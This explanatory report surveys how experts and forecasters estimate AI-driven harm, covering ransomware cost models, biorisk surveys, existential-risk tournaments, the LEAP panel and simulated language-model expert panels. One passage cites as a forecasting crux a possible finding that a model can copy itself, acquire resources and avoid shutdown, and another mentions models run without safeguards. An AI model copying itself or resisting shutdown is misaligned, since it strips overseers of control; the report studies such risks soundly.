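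Setting the baseline required considerable judgment. For example, one security company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 in early 2025, while another put it at $2.73 million for 2024. Murray and colleagues used $550,000 and assumed that 30% of victims pay, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack. They added $650,000 for recovery costs. A specialist reviewed each baseline.

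A reviewer who sees finished numbers may be inclined to accept them. To check for this, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities with reasons, having falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and three planted errors, and honest mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

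The panel estimated ten factors in the ransomware model at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, each with a best guess, limits, a confidence level and reasons. They did this twice, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between. Murray and colleagues say the process takes highly skilled people weeks or months. To save some effort, they left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time and used language models to make the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack.

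Splitting an attack into parts makes it easier to think about and shows where experts disagree. But Murray and colleagues point out that experts often know how likely an attack is to succeed overall without knowing every way it could happen. A detailed model can miss some of those ways. Experts may also picture different events when they estimate different steps, so multiplying their answers may give an estimate for an attack that none of them had in mind.

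### Why estimates of quantities varied more

Six of the ten factors were probabilities. The other four were quantities: the number of groups, their attempts, the ransom and the recovery cost. The experts' estimates varied much more for the quantities than for the probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, the variation grew for the quantities but stayed about the same for the probabilities.

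Part of the explanation is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of criminals or attempts has no such limit. If two experts estimate a step's chance of success at 85% and 95%, the higher estimate is only about 1.1 times the lower one, but if they estimate the number of criminal groups at 15 and 60, it is four times the lower one. Five of the steps the panel estimated had baselines of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%. Even if AI made all five certain to succeed, the chance of success for the whole attack would rise about ninefold, to just under 60%.

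The other reason is that the quantities depend on how criminals and victims behave, and a hacking test provides little evidence about that. Some experts thought that AI would bring in few new groups because the main barriers are trust and reputation. One criminal network had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously when they know the name behind it. Others expected newcomers to manage without such networks, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. A model could speed up the slow technical work and so allow more attempts, but more attempts would attract more attention. Higher ransom demands might put the victim out of business.

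One of the probabilities caused similar trouble, because experts disagreed sharply about whether a model that is good at hacking would make ransomware victims more likely to pay. Some argued that earlier models improved at everything together, so a good programmer was also a good negotiator. But newer training concentrates on mathematics and programming, which could weaken that link. Murray and colleagues accept that neither of their benchmarks is a good guide to negotiation. Any index that uses a hacking score to represent a wider set of criminal skills depends on the same link.

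Multiplying the estimates makes the experts' disagreements larger. If one expert's estimate is 1.5 times another's on each of the four main factors, the first expert's total is about five times the second's. Murray and colleagues preserve this spread by keeping each expert's answers together. A computer draws a random value from one expert's range for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times for every expert. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor therefore produces some very high totals.

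They also avoid multiplying best guesses. People usually give the value they think most likely, but if the range stretches much further upwards than downwards, the average is higher than that. For quantities, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

With a minimum of 5 criminal groups, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 60, the mean is 17.5. A builder who used the most likely value instead would understate the expected harm by more than 40%.

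### Checking the experts' confidence against their colleagues

Nobody knows the true answers to these questions, so Murray and colleagues checked whether experts were less certain when their best guesses were far from everyone else's, as they reasoned experts should be. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of each range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A score of 1 means that the expert gave the widest ranges exactly where they differed most from their colleagues, and 0 means that there was no such pattern.

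The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as certain when disagreeing with everyone as when agreeing with them. That may be overconfidence, but someone who has investigated ransomware gangs for years could have good reason to trust their own figure over the group's. The score is based on the assumption that all the experts have the same information, and Murray and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure accuracy. The whole panel could be far from the truth and still score well. Giving the high scorers more influence on a risk weight would therefore be a mistake.

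A few individual answers were also puzzling. One expert gave a figure for use with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of capability. They may have been careless, or they may have thought AI made no difference to that factor.

The choice of benchmark also affected the results. Some factors used Cybench and others used BountyBench, which tests models on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks, perhaps because they are more relevant to real attacks or because the five chosen tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. If the wider range is the reason, the harm that experts appear to attribute to one more step of hacking skill depends partly on how far apart in difficulty the test's designers placed the steps.

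The model also assumes that companies keep protecting themselves as they do now while attackers get better AI. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but for a capability that is still several years away, the model assumes that defences won't improve in that time.

### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

Biological risks have no yearly losses to start from, so researchers have asked about the final outcome instead of multiplying estimates of many parts. The largest study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what language models could do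 by early 2026.

The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers, despite their usual scepticism about extreme outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the results, also reports forecasts that assume new protections. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two protections were also in place. These were safeguards on the models, including measures to stop users from getting round their restrictions, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers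 and orders.

On these figures, the capability adds 0.95 percentage points to yearly risk without the protections, but with them the risk is only 0.1 points above the baseline. A weight for biological skill could therefore be more than nine times larger without the protections than with them. The comparison is rough, because screening would probably also reduce the risk from people who don't use AI, and the 0.3% baseline assumes no new screening. Even so, the weight isn't fully specified unless its builder states which protections it assumes.

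The experts also saw slightly more danger in a high test score (1.5%) than in AI that lets half of non-experts make a virus (1.25%), which is odd because the second condition is much closer to actual harm. The difference is small and may be due to chance. The experts may also have inferred many further abilities from the test score, whereas the second condition described a single ability.

The change in the median estimate can differ from the typical expert's uplift. Suppose three experts' estimates rise from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.4%, and from 2% to 2.1%. The median rises by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but two of the three experts think the capability adds only 0.1 points. A builder who wants to measure marginal harm should calculate each expert's uplift before pooling the results.

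The probabilities also don't measure how many people would die beyond the first 100,000. At that minimum, an extra 1.2 percentage points of yearly risk means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A related report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that certain gains in AI capability might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, which it equates with 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and about $8 million per life. With assumptions like these, a builder can compare biological risk with the dollar losses in the ransomware model, but the assumed size of the epidemic then affects the weight as much as its probability does.

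### When the condition came true early

Most participants expected AI to reach the capabilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. But when Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they found that it already matched the top virologists in April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

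Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk was now 1.5%. But people who learn that a condition was met five years early may change their minds about what it means. They might decide that the test was easier, or shows less about practical skill, than they had thought. They may also have pictured AI advancing faster in every way when they first answered.

A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't adopt the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the threshold. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. This isn't a strict test of the earlier estimates, because the panel was different and the definition of the outbreak now required either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.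 Still, if forecasters had generally accepted that reaching the threshold raised the risk fivefold, the median should have risen at least somewhat.

The same survey could also check its forecasters more directly, against a randomised trial that a nonprofit called Active Site was running. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some without their biological safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with language models to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

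Murray and colleagues had recommended this kind of experiment after the hacking pilot, when they couldn't tell whether success on puzzles predicts success in real criminal work. In biology, at least, the result supported the sceptics. By mid-2025 a model had matched top virologists on written questions, but access to such models didn't measurably help beginners in the laboratory. We can learn little from this about skilled attackers, hacking, or the much stronger models released since.

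Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result of the trial. The forecasters had been badly wrong about it, but most didn't think the result mattered much for the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of that risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Their estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range was much narrower in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial result and to being able to see other people's forecasts. Since the forecasters had both, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from new evidence and how much from following the group.

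The forecasters also considered future trials with newer models, and their answers come closer to a usable weight than anything in the hacking pilot. The median forecast of yearly outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with language models completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each extra percentage point of novice success added a little over 0.02 percentage points of risk. That rate was much the same across the range, so a single weight would describe the relationship fairly well.

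When the success rate rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the estimated risk only slightly more than doubles. This makes sense because the survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and helping novices would do little to change the risk from such accidents or from trained scientists. Making a virus is also only one part of causing an epidemic.

The forecasters expected success rates with language models to reach 7% in a trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. By their own figures, that growth would add little more than a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk. But the earlier panel had expected the virology result about five years later than it came, and Parry and colleagues note that models' test scores have outpaced most forecasters' expectations. Conditional questions help here because they separate the forecast of the date from the estimate of added risk. If novices reach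 25% sooner than expected, a builder can still use the panel's estimate of how much risk that level of skill adds.

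## Forecaster surveys and the size of expert disagreement

The laboratory trial gave forecasters a known answer to compare with their own, which a Delphi panel seldom gets. Forecasting tournaments and repeated surveys are designed to allow the same comparison. The organisers give every question a date and a rule for deciding what happened, put it to both specialists and superforecasters, and score the forecasts when the date arrives. Because both groups answer the same questions, the results also show how much they disagree and whether the disagreement would change a risk weight or only the general level of worry.

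*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes tying forecasters' pay to proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. The best-known rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 30% and 0.25 if they say 10%.

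The scoring rule is much less effective for catastrophes. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 12% scores 0.0144, so a sixfold disagreement about the risk changes the score by only 0.014. Many of the questions below also run to 2050 or 2100, so forecasts on them may not be scored for decades.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part; Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then worked in teams to discuss the forecasts and write up the main arguments for high and low ones. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written reasons.

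Forecasters can't be rewarded today for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and got a better score for closer predictions. The organisers call this reciprocal scoring. They hope that people who are good at it are also good long-range forecasters, but so far they have evidence of a link only for short-range questions.

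The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked the most serious questions about pathogens only in surveys before and after the main tournament, because written arguments might have given an attacker ideas. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 14 biology specialists, including eight graduate students, answered the first survey and only seven answered the second.

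These were the median final estimates for the period to 2100, with catastrophe again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Cause | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
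| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The specialists' figures come from about 30 people who worked on AI, 13 who worked on nuclear weapons and seven who worked on biological risk. Each group rated its own subject, so the ranking in those columns combines figures from different groups.

The specialists and superforecasters differ in how they rank the risks as well as in the probabilities they give. The specialists' estimates are highest for AI on both outcomes, while the superforecasters' are highest for AI only on extinction. The second most likely cause of extinction is engineered pathogens in the specialists' estimates and nuclear weapons in the superforecasters'. Williams writes that every group considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which doesn't fit the specialists' estimates of 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear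 weapons.

Suppose a builder turned the catastrophe estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens into weights. The weights would be 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13 using the specialists' estimates, and 0.31, 0.58 and 0.12 using the superforecasters'. The pathogen weight is almost the same for both groups, although the specialists thought that risk nearly four times as high, because they also gave higher estimates for the other two risks. With the extinction estimates, the weights would be 0.66, 0.12 and 0.22 for the specialists and 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02 for the superforecasters. AI would get more weight under the superforecasters' estimates than under the specialists', even though the superforecasters thought it only an eighth as likely to cause extinction.

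A difference in level alone would cancel out like this, and part of the gap between specialists and superforecasters is such a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biology and nuclear weapons. But the size of the gap varied by risk. It was widest for AI in percentage points, while the largest ratio was for extinction from engineered pathogens, where the specialists' median was 100 times the superforecasters'.

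The biology answers are also hard to reconcile. The specialists expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters expected two. But for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the specialists' medians were zero, while the superforecasters' added up to about 0.19. Yet the specialists saw a greater chance than the superforecasters did of an engineered pathogen killing 800 million people by 2100. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster. Or the specialists may have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. A builder who adds up the estimates for each route could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who asks for the total.

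The sources of disagreement about nuclear weapons were easier to identify. The specialists' estimate of the risk of catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate of the risk of extinction was seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Participants also used different historical rates. Some counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, while others counted none because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were too small to qualify as catastrophes. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate tenfold or more. Forecasters had even less history to use for AI.

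### Which group to trust

The experts were far from a random sample of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also had a higher dropout rate (51%) than the superforecasters (19%). As with the Delphi study's volunteers, the people who joined and stayed may have been the most worried.

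Reciprocal scores favour the lower estimates. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% for specialists and 1.82% for superforecasters, which removes most of the nearly sixfold gap between the groups. But that 3% comes from five people. Hadshar adds that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists' answers. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their higher scores don't show that their low estimates are right.

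Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody could soon prove them wrong. That explanation could apply to the superforecasters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so those results don't settle the disagreement either.

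Four months of discussion changed few minds, and some participants blamed the format. One recalled that replies to a forecast often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. The same participant said that most of the dozen people on the team were anonymous. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads.

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world to a comparable degree. Under that assumption, the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among specialists. Without it, their medians for extinction caused by AI were 0.225% and 2%. The ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six, but the difference in percentage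 points grew.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a follow-up study with fewer people and more time. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" specialists whom they expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group.

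The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

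The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them gave policy responses as the reason, as governments and the public were then reacting to the newly released GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts on reflection and four lowered them.

The two groups' final medians differ by a factor of about 170. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so this gap doesn't measure how divided the field is. Estimates also varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. As a ratio, the most worried sceptic's estimate was much closer to that of the least worried member of the concerned group than to that of the least worried sceptic.

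Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the gap wasn't due to poor understanding. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger said in an interview that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have brought agreement (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast, most of which would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. To see how much a crux C matters, one can split a forecast into two cases:

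P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)

Karger said in the interview that the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to about 1%. By the formula, their forecast would fall only to about 0.09% if the finding never came, so they expected the answer to hardly change their forecast. For the median pair of opponents, the answer to the METR question would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

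For setting risk weights, how much the sceptics would change their estimate matters more than how likely they thought that change was. They would raise their estimate tenfold if AI demonstrated one particular set of abilities, and anyone setting the weights needs conditional estimates like this. Progress in many other AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects weren't strong cruxes for either side, so a score that gave every benchmark a similar weight would be a poor guide to what either group feared. The two sides also feared different things, with the sceptics' leading cruxes being about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, and the concerned group's about research on making AI systems follow human intentions.

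Much of the disagreement was about timing, and the two groups differed far more about this century than about the next thousand years. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in wellbeing.

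The two groups differed most in how they reasoned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader suggested that this difference follows from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against the concerned group's argument. The groups did not resolve this dispute in eight weeks of work, and a panel asked for risk weights is unlikely to do so.

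### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and is due to last at least three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, people who work at AI companies, and policy researchers), as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

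Most of the people Murphy and colleagues hoped to include never took part. Of the 1,640 industry candidates they listed, for example, only 57 had completed a survey by the first report. They adjusted the results so that the panel matched the observable traits of the people they originally set out to recruit, and the main conclusions didn't change. This adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how worried people were before they joined.

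The experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the experts expected slightly more progress. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were also small. Individual experts disagreed much more. The quarter with the highest forecasts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved medicines in the United States in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest expected less than 10%.

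Murphy and colleagues also compared this disagreement with the doubt that each expert expressed by giving a range. Doubt within individual forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts for 51%. A small example shows what such a split means:

total variance = average variance within forecasts + variance between forecasts

Suppose three experts forecast next year's cybercrime losses at $30 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, each with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the centre) of $16 billion. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is 256 within each forecast. The variance between the three central figures is about 267, so disagreement accounts for 51% of the total of 523. Someone who relied on one expert would report a standard deviation of $16 billion, but the combined forecasts imply about $23 billion. Using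 only the spread of the central figures would understate the uncertainty by about as much. Adding experts would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty within each forecast or the disagreement between them.

The 49–51 split comes from the panel's first three surveys, which covered AI progress, scientific discovery and the adoption of AI. It includes only questions on which forecasters could express a range. It shouldn't be applied to estimates of catastrophe, where the 2022 and 2023 results suggest that individuals differ far more.

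### Wave 4 on AI research

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI research and development. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups agreed closely on most questions. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. Experts gave even odds that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion, and superforecasters gave even odds for 2033.

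Even when the medians agreed, forecasters could be wrong and individuals could disagree. The median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that the set had 15 problems, so the 2030 forecast meant solving five of them. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

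These forecasts help a builder judge how fast AI research might speed up, but not how much danger each step would add. The panel could agree on the number of data centres and still disagree about the weight for AI research.

### Wave 9 on catastrophe and cybercrime

The Institute asked about harm directly in May and June 2026. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

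| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts estimate that rapid AI progress would multiply the risk of catastrophe over the century by five, an increase of eight percentage points, but raise cybercrime losses by only about half. Comparing scenarios comes closer to measuring marginal harm than a single total would, but it can't provide a separate weight for each capability because the rapid scenario improves them all at once. Nobody asked the experts how much of the added catastrophe risk came from better hacking, better biology or faster AI research.

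In their written reasons, many respondents expected deception to drive the cybercrime losses, through faked voices and videos, automated targeting and personal messages. This is a further reason for caution about the cybercrime figures, because a builder who used reported losses to set the weight for hacking would be counting harm that depends largely on persuasion.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. For a harm not measured in deaths, the median expert saw roughly a 25%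 chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

A builder would need to know how likely each of the two scenarios is to combine them into one overall figure. In the panel's first survey, members predicted how the panel would judge progress in 2030. The 23% reported for rapid progress is therefore closer to the share of the panel they expected to choose "rapid" than to the probability it seemed to be. If everyone expected 23% to choose "rapid" and most of the rest to choose "moderate", they could all think rapid progress very unlikely. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem.

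The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues were more pessimistic. Even if governments and companies adopted practical protections, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24. The LEAP experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of any AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Assuming no new protections, the Delphi panel gave nearly as high a chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, with catastrophe defined as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and they cover total harm instead of single events. Those differences could explain some of the gap, but who sat on each panel probably matters too.

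### Do specialists and superforecasters agree more about misuse?

Several results suggest that specialists and superforecasters agree about the risk of people misusing AI and disagree mainly about the risk of humans losing control of it. In the biorisk study by Williams and colleagues, the two groups gave similar answers on epidemics. The six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also gave similar median estimates, though with high uncertainty. In the 2022 tournament, the groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed almost eightfold. If this pattern holds, someone setting the weights could trust those for hacking and biology more than the one for loss of control.

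These are the main questions that both groups answered:

| Area | Question | Specialists or experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Novices completing the laboratory tasks with language models | 40% (virologists) | 16% |
| Biology | Catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 3% | 0.8% |
| Biology | Extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI research | Capacity of the largest data centres in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
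| AI in general | Event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| AI in general | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI in general | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Biology has both close agreement and the widest gap in the table. Parry and colleagues found that virologists expected far more novices to succeed than superforecasters did, but the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. Individual forecasts can also differ widely when medians are similar, as the 200-fold range in Parry and colleagues' first survey showed.

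The table has no row for hacking because none of these studies reports a comparable pair of estimates. The Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives cybercrime forecasts only for experts. The best evidence of disagreement about hacking is the split between the two groups in the malware pilot, but a builder can't infer from it whether superforecasters would agree with either group.

Loss of control has no separate row either. The tournament's AI questions covered disasters by any route, and participants mentioned AI-designed pathogens and nuclear weapons as possible means. A 3% estimate for extinction could therefore include a good deal of risk from misuse.

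The severity of the outcome seems to explain the pattern better than whether it involves misuse. The groups nearly agree about an AI-driven event with 50 deaths, but they disagree about AI killing a tenth of humanity and disagree even more about extinction. The gap also widens with severity for other risks. It grows from a factor of about four for catastrophe to 100 for extinction with engineered pathogens, and from two to seven with nuclear weapons.

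Asking about a nearer date doesn't by itself bring agreement. The specialists' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.35% against 0.01%), about seven times for 2050 and under six times for 2100. The ratio grows as the date gets closer and the event becomes less likely. The biorisk study probably found agreement partly because it asked about 100,000 deaths, a much less extreme outcome than the ones in the tournament.

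The similar medians for epidemics are weak grounds for giving biology a firmer weight than loss of control until someone asks the same specialists and superforecasters about misuse and loss of control, using the same death toll and date for both. The severity threshold a builder chooses may matter more. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI is less than three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. By the specialists' estimates, it is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe and three times as likely to cause extinction.

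## Language models in place of human experts

Asking the same specialists and superforecasters about both misuse and loss of control would require another panel, and human panels are slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years. There is rarely money to reconvene a panel when new evidence arrives.

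Some researchers therefore replace human experts with a simulated panel, a group of language-model instances that answer the elicitation questions. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot with one in five minutes for $1.69. At that price, a builder could ask about every capability at every level every week, but it is much less clear whether the answers are good enough to set risk weights.

### How a simulated panel works

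Lorenz and Fritz start with five instances of one model and give each a persona, which is a short description of an expert's job, background and way of reasoning. For the hacking questions, the personas were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five get the same question and evidence, and each separately returns an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.

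Another instance acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming who made them or recommending a number. The five panellists then revise their answers, and a formula pools the results. Lorenz and Fritz mostly use the mean, or the median where a few very high answers would distort the mean.

The procedure closely copies a human Delphi but gives the organisers more control. They can remove one piece of evidence, reword the question or swap the underlying model while keeping everything else the same, whereas human panellists who answer a reworded question still remember their first answers.

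### Tests on benchmark results

Nobody knows how much harm a given level of hacking skill adds, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on a related quantity whose values are known. They took published results from three hacking benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate, and asked the panels to estimate it from the other systems' results and descriptions.

The panels estimated success rates accurately. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the mean error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models don't seem to have simply remembered the scores, because their errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the Cybench results without any context.

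The GPT-5.1 panel's correlation of 0.97 on BountyBench is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark has three types of task, and AI systems are far better at patching software flaws than detecting them, so guessing the average for each type would give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlations averaged only 0.71.

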